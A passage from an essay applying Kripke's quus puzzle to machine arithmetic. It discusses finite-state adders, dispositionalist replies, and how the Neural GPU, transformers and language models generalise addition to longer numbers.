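No machine of this kind can compute Kripke's quus, however many states it has, so quus is not among the rivals. For 8 quus 6, which is 14, the machine must write 4 in the units column, but for 68 quus 6, which is 5, it must write 5. The units digits are 8 and 6 in both cases, and the machine has to write its answer for them before it reaches the 6 in the tens column of 68.

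A machine can still give 5 for 68 + 57, because the last digit of 125 is also 5. It needs four states. One is the starting state, two are the ordinary states for carry 0 and carry 1, and the machine enters the fourth only if the units digits are 8 and 7. In that state it behaves as if it had a carry of 1, unless the next digits are 6 and 5, when it writes 0 and carries nothing. It therefore writes 005 for 68 + 57. It also gives 105 for 168 + 57, since what it writes in the tens column can't depend on whether a hundreds digit follows. This machine passes all 200 tests, which are conclusive only for machines with at most two states.

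Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester who can't look inside a machine rarely has reason to assume it has few states, since each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number. They prove that the W-method and several related methods detect far more rivals than their inventors had shown. For the adder, allowing for one extra state takes 20,000 tests. The original guarantee was that these tests catch every rival with up to three states. The new guarantee also covers any rival whose every state is at most one column away from either the start or the state after 5 + 5. Such a rival can have up to 201 states. The four-state machine is one such rival, and the 20,000 tests include 68 + 57.

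These tests can fail to rule out a rival that counts columns. A machine that adds correctly for the first L columns and writes 0 in every later column computes addition modulo 10^L. Its current state is all it retains from earlier columns, so if it is in the same state after column 3 as after column 8, it must treat columns 4 and 9 alike. It therefore has to keep count of the columns to change its behaviour after column L.

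By the theorem, a rival with n states that matches the adder on all inputs of up to n + 1 columns matches it everywhere. The rival here matches the adder for L columns and then departs from it, so L must be smaller than n + 1, and the rival needs at least L states. The obvious design has 2L states, with two for most positions so that it can also remember the carry. A rival that goes wrong only after L carries in a row would also have to count them.

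Finite tests can therefore show which unbounded function a machine computes, if we know an upper limit on its number of states and it uses the same table for every column. We have to establish that limit, because even a small machine can have a vast number of states. A machine that adds correctly for only the first 10^80 columns needs at least 10^80 states, but fewer than 270 on/off switches can supply them.

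Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, prove a similar result about learning, for machines that only accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. If the true machine has c states, a learner that always picks the simplest machine that fits will find it when given all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols. This is one less than 2c − 1 because accepting and rejecting states start in separate groups. But a learner that isn't given c cannot determine when the strings it has seen are long enough.

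For context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth, Chen and colleagues show that no computable formula gives a sufficient length for the examples. The same learner still succeeds eventually, by a 1967 result of Gold's. A machine with a fixed number of states also cannot do multiplication. To square a power of ten such as 1,000 digit by digit, it has to keep track of how many zeros came before the 1, and there is no limit to how many there could be.

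### The premise that the sceptic attacks

Kripke's sceptic can accept all of this mathematics. Vaandrager and Melse explain that without some restriction on the rivals, no finite set of tests is enough. If the longest test has N symbols, a machine could behave correctly for N symbols and differently afterwards. Kripke makes the same argument about a person's past answers. The sceptic will therefore deny that we are entitled to the restriction. He can say that perhaps "do the same in the next column" always meant doing the same up to column L, just as "count" might have meant "quount".

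A machine's parts can give us evidence beyond its answers. If an engineer opens the adder and finds one switch for the carry and nothing that could count columns, that is evidence about columns nobody has tested, because a rival machine that changes its rule at column L has to contain something that registers column L. This also gives a definite sense to Lewis's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big. We can count the machine's states instead of appealing to natural properties.

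The engineer can't show that the switch will never wear out. Kripke's general argument against appealing to machines also applies to the question of whether wear would count as a malfunction.

### Simple steps in people

Several philosophers answer the finitude objection for people in a similar way. Blackburn's appeal to repeated procedures is an early version. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, discusses a later one by Neil Tennant, who thinks the sceptic asks too much of the adder. On his view, we can check that people can add by showing them any short stretch of a written calculation and asking whether it is correct, rather than asking for the sum of two enormous numbers. They need only a look-up table for single digits and the ability to carry and to take the columns in order.

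The most developed version is in Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2018). Guardo's *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021) explains how it works. People answer some small sums at once, but for 1,091 + 2,906 they work through the columns to reach 3,997. When the numbers are too long for them to finish, they are still disposed to carry out the step for each column. Warren calls these linked dispositions a composite disposition to give whatever answer the steps would produce together. Guardo imagines someone who adds so slowly that they would be dead by the fourteenth column, but who can still work out 1 + 3 and write down the result.

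In terms of the digit table, Warren proposes that people mean addition because they are disposed to follow each of the 200 rows and pass the carry to the left. This avoids Boghossian's objection about enormous brains, since adding the trillionth column doesn't require a larger brain than adding the first. Guardo, who rejects Warren's theory as a whole, finds this part of it promising.

Podlaskowski is less satisfied, because adding also requires taking the columns in order. Someone with a wandering mind and almost no working memory might get every column of a ten-column sum right and still fail to add the numbers, because they keep losing their place. Podlaskowski thinks we are all in this position when the sum is long enough, because our disposition to move on to the next column runs out. The finitude objection then returns. Podlaskowski calls this the combination problem.

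The two-state adder suggests a reply. At each step, the person needs only the carry and the next column to the left, and writing the carry above that column marks their place. The step is no harder after a trillion columns than after ten. People would fail to get that far because they get tired and die, and the sceptic will ask why that failure shouldn't count.

Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that nobody has an unlimited disposition to add. They are replying to C. B. Martin and John Heil, who hold that people have a disposition to add that other factors sometimes block. Handfield and Bird compare a person to a pile of uranium with a fail-safe device that drops boron rods into it when radiation rises, preventing a meltdown. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and device together are not. They treat a person's memory and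 lifespan as part of the person in the same way, so the limits on these also limit the person's disposition to add.

This argument has less force against Warren's account, because that account starts from short steps that people can perform. The uranium example also helps Warren a little, because it shows that a part can have a disposition that the whole lacks. Whatever enables a person to add one column might therefore have no built-in limit, even though the person does.

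Podlaskowski's own solution leaves the limits out of the description. Imagining a person with an unlimited memory is an idealisation, which replaces a real quantity with an invented one. There are many ways to invent a quantity, and choosing between them brings back the circularity Kripke found in imagining a larger brain. An abstraction omits the quantity, as when a physicist describes a pendulum without mentioning its temperature. Podlaskowski argues that there is only one way to omit a quantity, so the sceptic can't exploit a choice between alternatives.

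This works only if memory is separable from the ability to add, and Podlaskowski considers the objection that in a neural network it isn't. The same nodes and weights determine what the network can do and how much it can remember, so ignoring its memory limits means ignoring part of the network. Podlaskowski replies that the brain has distinct subsystems, and cites research suggesting that the ones for mental arithmetic work separately from the ones for memory capacity. That may be right about brains, but it doesn't help with an artificial network that consists only of nodes and weights. For such a network, we would have to find the digit table and the carry inside it, or prove in some other way that it adds correctly at every length.

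Podlaskowski also points out that the use of some words doesn't break down into short steps. Anyone who understands "and" can infer "p and q" from p together with q. But p might be a sentence too long to read in a lifetime, and the inference can't be divided into smaller steps. Podlaskowski calls this the input problem. It doesn't arise for addition, because numerals divide into digits, but because of it an account like Warren's may not extend to all words.

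### Mistakes in the steps

Martin Kusch, whom Podlaskowski quotes, doubts that repeating a calculation must lead to the right result. Someone who gets each column right 999 times in 1,000, with independent errors, has about a 37 per cent chance of getting every column of a 1,000-column sum right, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance with 10,000 columns. So even a reliable adder who lived long enough to finish a very long sum would almost certainly get a wrong answer. To get the sum from this person's dispositions, we have to combine what they would usually do at each step rather than take the answer they would finally write. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Warren accepts that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the error problem.

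Other people, like Smith with 19 + 19, make the same mistake every time. *Katz's Good Angel Versus Kripke's Evil Demon* (Nekhaev, 2025) describes someone who never carries and so answers 4446786815 to 6578893478 + 8978993447, when the sum is 15557886925. This method agrees with addition on the infinitely many pairs in which no column adds up to more than 9. A machine for it needs only one state, so by the theorem it must differ from addition on some input of at most 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 columns, as it does on 19 + 19. Agreement on infinitely many sums can therefore be weaker evidence than agreement on a few well-chosen ones.

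Tests can show which of these two methods a person uses, but they don't answer the error objection. Warren's reply relies on normal situations, in which nothing interferes with a person's thinking. The person must give the same answer in the overwhelming majority of these situations, and the proportion of other answers must approach zero as the person makes more attempts.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, argues that the last condition doesn't rule out every rival. Berg's example is "temporal quadding", which means quadding on every attempt whose number is prime and adding on the rest. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers but less than 8 per cent of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. If someone always gives the sum, the proportion of their attempts that depart from temporal quadding therefore also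 approaches zero.

No machine with a fixed number of states can keep picking out the primes for ever, so a limit on states would stop a machine from actually behaving like this. But the limit doesn't answer Berg's sceptic, who suggests that the person means temporal quadding and makes a mistake whenever they give 125 on a prime-numbered attempt. The sceptic isn't predicting that anyone will answer 5.

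Guardo's main objection, the privilege argument, would apply even if Warren's conditions picked out addition and nothing else. A person who answers 125 when sober may be disposed to answer 5 under LSD. Warren has to explain why the sober disposition determines what "+" means. Replying that the sober disposition gives the right answers is circular, since which answers are right depends on what "+" means. Appealing to ideal conditions is circular too, as Kripke argued.

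Guardo considers the appeal to standard conditions the most promising reply, but rejects it too. Berg illustrates the difficulty by noting that people would answer differently without oxygen, yet we don't say that oxygen interferes with their thinking. Warren can say that human minds evolved in air that contains oxygen. This picks out the normal conditions without mentioning addition, but it's hard to see why the conditions in which our minds evolved should decide which answers are correct.

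Guardo argues that a theory that identifies meaning with certain dispositions should explain what is special about them, and that other theories have to meet a similar demand. In neuroscience, for example, researchers who claim that the neocortex stores our general knowledge support this with brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage.

In *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, Guardo (2023) argues that philosophers have underestimated how general Kripke's challenge is. The sceptic can question the answer 125 even if the person has already given it for 68 + 57. The digit table can't help in that case, because its advantage is that it extends a few known steps to sums nobody has reached.

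## The Neural GPU and numbers of two thousand bits

A machine that adds column by column can take numbers of any length, but somebody has to supply its digit table. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) had a network learn a procedure from examples instead. They trained it on numbers of up to 20 binary digits, or bits, and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. Its design does not limit the length of the input, so a researcher can test it on any sum that fits in the computer's memory.

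### One step, repeated

The network reads a sum as a row of symbols, with the lowest bit of each number first. For 5 + 14, the input is 1010+0111, and the right output is 11001, which is 19. Each symbol has its own place in the network, and each place holds 96 values. At every step, the network recalculates the values at each place from those at the same place and a few neighbouring places, using the same weights everywhere.

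The network takes one step for each input symbol. Two 20-bit numbers and a plus sign make 41 symbols, so it takes 41 steps. For two 2,000-bit numbers it takes 4,001 steps, with the same 30,000 or so weights. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the network to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by one fixed rule based on the state of their neighbours.

Sharing the weights excludes some quus-like rivals. The network can't store one digit table for the first 20 columns and another for the rest, because it has no separate weights for the later columns. It could still treat the later columns differently, because a place at the end of the row has no neighbour on one side and the network counts the missing values as 0. The effects can spread inwards step by step, so the values at a place may come to depend on its distance from the end.

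### Right answers at 100 times the training length

Kaiser and Sutskever counted an answer as right only if every bit was right. They compared the Neural GPU with a network that had a stack for storing symbols, and with an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time. These are the percentages of sums that each got right:

| Bits in each number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
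| **20** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **25** | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| **100** | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| **200** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **2,000** | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without a single error in the tests.

These results come from a search over 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights. Usually only a few of the 729 networks worked on 2,000-bit numbers, although many more worked on 200-bit ones. In multiplication, almost all of them had fitted the training examples. Networks that gave the same answers for short numbers therefore gave different answers for long ones, and most of the training runs produced a quus-like rival to the correct function.

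Larger networks succeed somewhat more often. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained networks on 13 tasks, with 15 random starts for each. With the smallest networks, 41 per cent of runs got more than 99 per cent of the longer test inputs right, compared with 53 per cent with the largest, even though every run had learned its training data.

### Carries that travel too far

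Price and colleagues' addition networks correctly added more than 99 per cent of random sums much longer than those in training. They did far worse when a carry had to pass through many columns, as in 99,999,999 + 1. Binary networks typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 columns, and most decimal networks became unreliable after six.

Price and colleagues trained a decimal network from 1,121 random starts and recorded the length of carry at which each trained network began to fail more than half the time. For 94 per cent of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 columns. For nearly all the others it was at least 33, and the highest was 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry through 1,000 columns would take 200 million training runs.

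Adding long carries to the training set let the networks handle longer carries, but there was still a limit. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that. The networks usually handled carries of 20 columns but not carries of 30.

Multiplication networks also had trouble with carries, and they had another problem that is harder to explain. One network answered 2 × 2 correctly, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. With the same padding, its answer to 2 × 1 ended in 07 and its answer to 2 × 4 ended in 28, as if the 2 were a 7. The network also wrote a run of stray digits further to the left. Networks from different random starts failed on different padded pairs, so averaging the outputs of several networks removes this problem. Averaging doesn't help with long carries, because all the networks fail on them.

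### Why random sums miss these failures

A carry passes through a binary column only if exactly one of the two bits is 1, which has a probability of 1/2. In decimal the two digits must add up to 9, which has a probability of 1/10. For 20 given columns in a row, the probabilities are:

> binary: (1/2)^20, or about 1 in a million
>
> decimal: (1/10)^20, or 1 in 10^20

A carry can start in many places in a long sum. In binary, a column starts a carry if both bits are 1, which has a probability of 1/4, and a 2,000-bit sum has 1,980 columns with at least 20 more to their left. A carry therefore passes through 20 columns in about one random sum in 2,100. A network that failed on every such sum would still get about 99.95 per cent of random sums right. In decimal, someone testing a million random 100-digit sums a second would wait nearly 90,000 years, on average, for such a carry.

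The longest carry in a random sum grows very slowly with the length of the numbers. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) gives a formula by which the longest carry averages about 10 columns for 2,000-bit numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever's longest test numbers were 100 times as long as their training numbers, but most random sums of that length contain only carries that would fit into the 20 bits of a training number.

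Random training examples have the same gap. The limits that Price and colleagues found, 20 columns in binary and six in decimal, both correspond to odds of about one in a million. The networks may have learned to carry about as far as their training examples required. (In binary this may be partly a coincidence, since a 20-bit training number has no room for a longer carry.)

In a closed table, a researcher can check every entry instead of sampling. Zhechev and Walas (2026) did this in *NCPU* with small binary adders that, like the Neural GPU, repeat one learned local rule. Their adders for 8-bit numbers reached 100 per cent accuracy on random inputs during training. When they tested two of these adders on all 65,536 pairs of numbers, they found seven errors in the first and six in the second. A random test of 1,000 pairs would miss all seven errors in the first adder about nine times in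 ten.

There are about a trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers, and a computer checking a million pairs a second could finish in under two weeks. There are about 10^1204 pairs of 2,000-bit numbers, and even checking all of them would leave longer numbers unchecked.

A tester who suspects a particular failure can look for it directly. For example, the sum 11…1 + 1, with any number of 1s, tests a carry through the whole length of a number. A later paper on transformers, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), uses a test set with at least 500 sums for each length of carry. But such tests find only the failures that someone has thought of, and the school method of multiplication gives no reason to suspect that 99 leading zeros would matter.

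### A rival rule or a faulty adder

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, hold that a network has truly inferred an algorithm only if it works at every length without error. Their own improved networks did not meet this standard. All five got about 99 per cent of output bits right when multiplying 200-bit numbers, but most made a few errors even on short examples, sometimes including ones from the training set. The standard seems too strict, since people who make slips can still be adding. We need to know whether a Neural GPU's failures are like slips or follow some other rule.

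Quus describes these failures poorly. It differs from plus when the numbers are large, whereas a typical decimal network can add most random 100-digit numbers but would probably fail on 9,999,999,999 + 1. The padded multiplications fit quus even less well. A function of numbers must give the same answer for 2 × 2 however many leading zeros we write, so a network whose answer changes with the zeros is computing a function of numerals rather than numbers.

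A closer rival is addition in which a carry disappears after passing through eight columns. By this rule, 9,999,999,999 + 1 is 9,000,000,000. If a network always gave such answers, we would have some reason to say it followed this rule rather than plus. Scattered mistakes would suggest it was following plus badly. We can't distinguish these cases by the error rate alone.

Both patterns occur in language models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that Gemma and Mistral, which write an answer from left to right, seem to predict each carry from only the next column to the right. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so that column alone doesn't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. The models failed mostly on sums like this. When they wrote the first digit, their internal activity also contained little information about the last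 one. By contrast, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested several models from 2024 and 2025 and found that many of their carrying errors looked like independent slips. If each difficult carry independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)^n, which falls gradually as n grows.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) propose a general test along these lines. A model that has learned a rule should get worse gradually on longer inputs, because of limits on things like memory and precision. A sudden collapse suggests that it never learned the rule.

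The test is less reliable for a network that carries by passing on a signal. Suppose the signal loses 5 per cent of its strength at each column, and the network treats it as a carry only while it is above half strength. After 13 columns the strength is 0.95^13, or 0.51, and after 14 it is 0.49. Limited precision would then cause a sudden failure: the network would carry correctly through 13 columns and fail at the 14th every time, although it does the same thing at each column.

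This also makes an adder harder for the engineer to inspect. In a Neural GPU, the strength of the carry signal could show how many columns it had crossed, so the network could count columns without any extra states. An engineer who looked for a separate counter would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the network could carry through any number of columns.

We would therefore need to follow the carry through the network's steps. Zhechev and Walas did this with their adders. The carry moved as a wave, taking about 3.5 steps per bit. When they switched off one of the 16 values at every cell in an 8-bit adder, it still got 90 per cent of the sums without carries right, but only 18 per cent of those where a carry travelled three or more columns. When they switched off a different value in a second 8-bit adder, the figures were 90 and 0 per cent. This is good evidence that these adders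 pass a carry along instead of recognising whole patterns of digits.

A researcher could use the same methods on a Neural GPU that fails after eight columns, measuring the carry signal at each column and restoring it to full strength just before the point of failure. If the carry then travelled about another eight columns, the network would have a sound procedure for each column but a signal that fades. If restoring the signal made no difference, the network might instead be recognising short runs of 9s, which would be a rival rule with a definite limit. Either result would be better evidence about the untested sums than testing another million random ones.

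Some evidence points towards fading. Kaiser and Sutskever cut off certain values at fixed upper and lower limits, which makes them behave more like the 0s and 1s of a digital circuit. When Price and colleagues removed one such cut-off from their smallest networks, the share of runs that succeeded on longer inputs fell from 41 to 29 per cent. Freivalds and Liepins found that hard limits were the key to good results on long numbers. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, went further and rounded every cell to a definite symbol after each step, so small errors could not build up. After training on 16-bit numbers, this network correctly added 11…1 + 1 with a million bits in 1,000,001 steps.

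Wei's network, however, was trained on the correct result of each single step, so it did not have to learn the procedure for addition from sums and their answers alone, as the Neural GPU did. Rounding can preserve a correct procedure over a million columns, but it would preserve a rival rule equally well.

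## Transformers asked to add longer numbers than they were trained on

The Neural GPU applies one set of weights to every column, so a longer sum only requires more steps. A transformer also applies the same weights to every token, but it uses attention to find the digits to combine, and attention by itself ignores order. A standard transformer therefore gives each token a position code, a list of numbers that marks it as first, second and so on.

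If the network learns these codes and its training sums never fill more than 80 positions, the code for position 81 gets no training, like a blank row for 113 in the network that adds modulo 113. Some designs calculate the codes from a formula instead, so every position has one, but the rest of the network still hasn't been trained on the values for distant positions.

A transformer can fail on familiar sums when they are written in an unfamiliar layout. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums use all 200 rows of the digit table. The network got 92 per cent of them right on average over five runs. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 per cent. Training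 on both layouts raised accuracy on the sums with the extra zero to 44 per cent.

A random split would have missed this problem. Shintani filled in a digit table from a random 80 per cent of the two-digit sums, without a network, and the table gave the right answer to all the remaining sums. When Shintani instead withheld the sums with certain pairs of units digits, the table got none of them right because the rows it needed were missing.

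### Markers for the columns

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide addition into two tasks, finding the two digits that belong together and adding them with the carry. They expected finding the digits to be harder, because adding them involves only the rows of the digit table. Their results supported this. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits often went wrong on 11-digit numbers by adding a digit next to the right one.

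One remedy was to label the columns, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 and the network can match digits by their letters. Zhou and colleagues also wrote the numbers with the units digit first, and drew the position codes at random from a wide range so that the network would not depend on particular ones. They trained on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. The best of ten networks got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right.

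All ten networks were perfect up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Changing only the order of the training examples could also make a large difference. As with the Neural GPU, networks whose answers matched at every length in training gave different answers on longer numbers.

Longer training examples helped more than larger networks did. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer numbers. Those trained on 20 digits reached 25, those trained on 30 reached 45, and those trained on 40 reached 100. With the best type of position code, a network with ten times as many weights did no better. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that network size and the number of examples are often not what matters most. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) find that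 lengthening the examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues built the labels into the network. Their Abacus embeddings give every units digit one code, every tens digit another, and so on. During training, the codes start at a random number from 1 to 100, so a three-digit number might get 71, 72 and 73. In tests, they always start at 1. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached accuracies as high as 99 per cent on 100-digit sums, averaged over three runs. The best design also passed its data through the same layers more than once, a little like the Neural GPU.

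These networks could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length. The random starting point explains much of this. If the count starts at 100, the last digit of a 20-digit number gets code 119, and the sum of two such numbers can have an extra digit with code 120, so training had covered every code the test needed. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle positions it has not seen, and suggest widening the random range to allow longer numbers. Zhou and colleagues drew their labels from a set of 102 symbols, so they too would have run out soon after 100 digits.

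In both experiments, the column labels form a closed set, like the symbols in the 97-by-97 table. Every label and every digit appeared in training, but no training sum used a hundred labels. The test therefore resembles withholding the block of large numbers from that table, where each symbol appears in training and only the combinations are new. Unlike a random split of short sums, it can rule out a rival rule that departs from addition at 21 digits, but it can't rule out one that departs at 121.

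### Training on the network's own answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* used a transformer with no labels or position codes. Such a transformer can still pick up some information about order if each token attends only to earlier ones. The researchers first trained it on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. They then had it answer 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, added its answers to the training set without checking them, and trained it further. They repeated this process with 18-digit numbers and then longer ones, and the resulting network was nearly perfect at 100 digits.

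Nobody gave this network a correct answer to any sum longer than 16 digits. If it had started to answer 17-digit sums by a quus-like rule, the next round would have trained it to continue. It kept adding correctly through 84 rounds, which suggests that something in the network or its training strongly favoured addition. However, each round added only one digit, so the result is a long series of short extensions. In multiplication, wrong answers built up from round to round, and the researchers had to filter them by length and majority vote.

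Other designs add a part that can behave like the two-state adder. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits got no 100-digit sums right, while a hybrid that learned the carry as a change of state got every sum right up to 1,000 digits. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that transformers without such a part can usually add numbers only up to two to seven times the training length, even with special formats and position codes.

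### A Kripkean reading of the collapse

Barman and colleagues compare a network's training set to the finite list of sums that Kripke's adder has done, and success on some longer sums only adds to that list. They still used addition in their test of whether performance declines gradually or collapses suddenly.

They trained several existing language models on 50,000 sums each and tested them on slightly longer numbers. These are the percentages of sums that four of the models got right:

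| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM-135M** | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lucie-7B** | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Accumulated slips can't explain these figures. If Lucie-7B had the same small chance of error in every column, one or two more digits would lower its accuracy by only about a percentage point.

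Column markers in the style of Abacus embeddings raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from zero to 72.9 per cent on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training, and from zero to 34.2 per cent on numbers three or four digits longer. Barman and colleagues count this as a positive result but think it supports their diagnosis. They say the markers contain no rule for carrying and only constrain how the network extends its examples.

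Another test gave the models the rule for addition. The prompt instructed each model to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, delete the two digits it had used, and repeat. The model had to write down every step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right at 5 digits but 39 at 35 digits. Llama-3.1-70B got 82 right at 5 digits and none at 35.

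Most of the correct answers didn't come from the rule either. At 5 digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came after a correct series of steps. An appendix reports no correct series, which is hard to reconcile with the 24, but either figure supports the point. For 55900 + 40560, the model deleted the digits correctly but wrote 0 as the result for every column. Its steps lead to 100000, yet it gave the right answer, 96460.

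Across all lengths tested, the model's written carry was right about half the time, no better than always writing the same carry. Yet from 20 digits upwards, the model did better with the rule than without it. At 35 digits, it got 39 per cent right with the rule and 26 per cent when asked for the sum alone. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers helped it keep its place, even though it got the arithmetic in the steps wrong.

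In another test, the models had to turn a word problem into a formula and then apply it to new quantities. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. A model can therefore state a rule correctly and still make mistakes when applying it to large numbers.

### Stronger models, with and without tools

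The models in these experiments are small or fairly old, and Barman and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B from reasoning at length before answering. Stronger models do better, but those from 2025 still had trouble adding long numbers. Bie and colleagues asked several of them to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer.

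The most common kind of mistake for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was shifting one number a few places before adding it. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three from the left, so any other length leaves a shorter group at the end.

Models add much more accurately when they are allowed to reason first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 76.6 per cent of addition problems correctly with minimal reasoning and 98.4 per cent with maximal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 82.2 to 91 per cent.

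Gemini 2.5 Pro also did far better when Bie and colleagues let it run code. It usually wrote a short Python program, so Python did the adding and the model only had to copy the numbers in and the answer out. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

Newer models are better at arithmetic without tools. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

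### Three explanations for a collapse

A collapse doesn't by itself show that a network has failed to learn the rule. Suppose the two-state adder has a faulty reader that, from column 31 onwards, pairs each digit with the wrong digit of the other number. It would add 30-digit numbers correctly and get nearly all longer sums wrong, even though its digit table is complete and it carries properly.

Kripke's problem also does not predict a collapse on longer numbers, although Barman and colleagues suggest that it does. It concerns meaning, not prediction, and would arise equally for a network that added perfectly at every length anyone tried. The experiments show what networks do with longer numbers. A network might go wrong for at least three reasons: it may not represent the longer input properly, it may run out of some resource before it finishes, or it may be computing a different function.

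A researcher can test whether the input is the problem by rewriting a sum that the network already gets right. Shintani did this by writing sums with extra zeros, and the near-total failure that followed can't be due to harder arithmetic. Errors in which the network adds neighbouring digits, or shifts a whole number, also suggest that the input is the problem, as does the success of column markers. Since the markers contain no arithmetic, Qwen3-0.6B must have got whatever arithmetic it used on the longer sums from its training on shorter ones, so it seems to have learned more about addition than its score of zero suggested.

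Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test representation and procedure together, and they looked for evidence about representation inside Llama-3.2-1B. After they trained it with extra numerical information, they could read the last digit of the sum from its internal activity 84.8 per cent of the time, up from 12.7 per cent. The model still got only 0.1 per cent of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in its training. But the internal test used numbers from 0 to 999, so it doesn't show whether the model can represent an 18-digit number.

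If a network fails because it lacks some resource, such as layers or numerical precision, adding that resource should help and changing the training examples should not. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on 10-digit numbers failed at 11 digits, but one of the same size trained on 40-digit numbers could reach 100, so the first network's size did not cause its failure. A lack of working space probably did cause many of GPT-5's failures with minimal reasoning, because its weights were the same with minimal and maximal reasoning.

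Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested models from that year, without tools, on tasks that repeat one operation many times. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell more steeply with length than it would if errors were independent. The drop came at lengths from 7 to 344, so the inputs still fit within the roughly 100,000 tokens these models can take in.

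One of the tasks was to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, which involves no carrying. A model that handles short strings can evidently produce the next letter, but its accuracy collapsed on long strings. This is a problem for the idea that someone who has learned a rule should get worse only gradually as inputs get longer. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors at different positions affect one another, but they do not establish how.

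To show that a network computes a different function, we need a rule that predicts its wrong answers. Shintani found one after adding the three-digit layout to the training set. All the numbers in training were still below 100, so the hundreds digit of each answer was 1 if the tens column produced a carry and 0 if it didn't. Two rules fit these sums: add the hundreds digits and the carry, or just write the carry. They give different answers for larger numbers:

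> 241 + 320 = 561 by addition, but 61 if the hundreds digit only records the carry
>
> 289 + 173 = 462 by addition, but 162 if the hundreds digit only records the carry

When the network had to write the hundreds digit, it strongly preferred the carry to the true digit. More copies of the old training sums didn't change this, but sums chosen to separate the two rules reversed it. This is a quus-like rival in the report's sense, and a trained network had actually adopted it for that digit. (Even after the correction, the network got fewer than 5 per cent of three-digit sums right, because it now had trouble with the lower digits. In a larger network, further targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums to 82 per cent.)

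By contrast, the errors made by Zhou and colleagues' best type of network look more like slips than the result of a rival rule. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90 per cent of its wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit, and the mistakes followed no consistent pattern.

We can't tell from Lucie-7B's accuracy figures alone which explanation is right. A fixed resource limit seems unlikely, because accuracy collapses just past the training length. Padding the model's short sums with zeros would show whether unfamiliar positions are enough to cause the failure. If they aren't, the next step would be to look for a pattern in the wrong digits.

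### What we ask of children and chips

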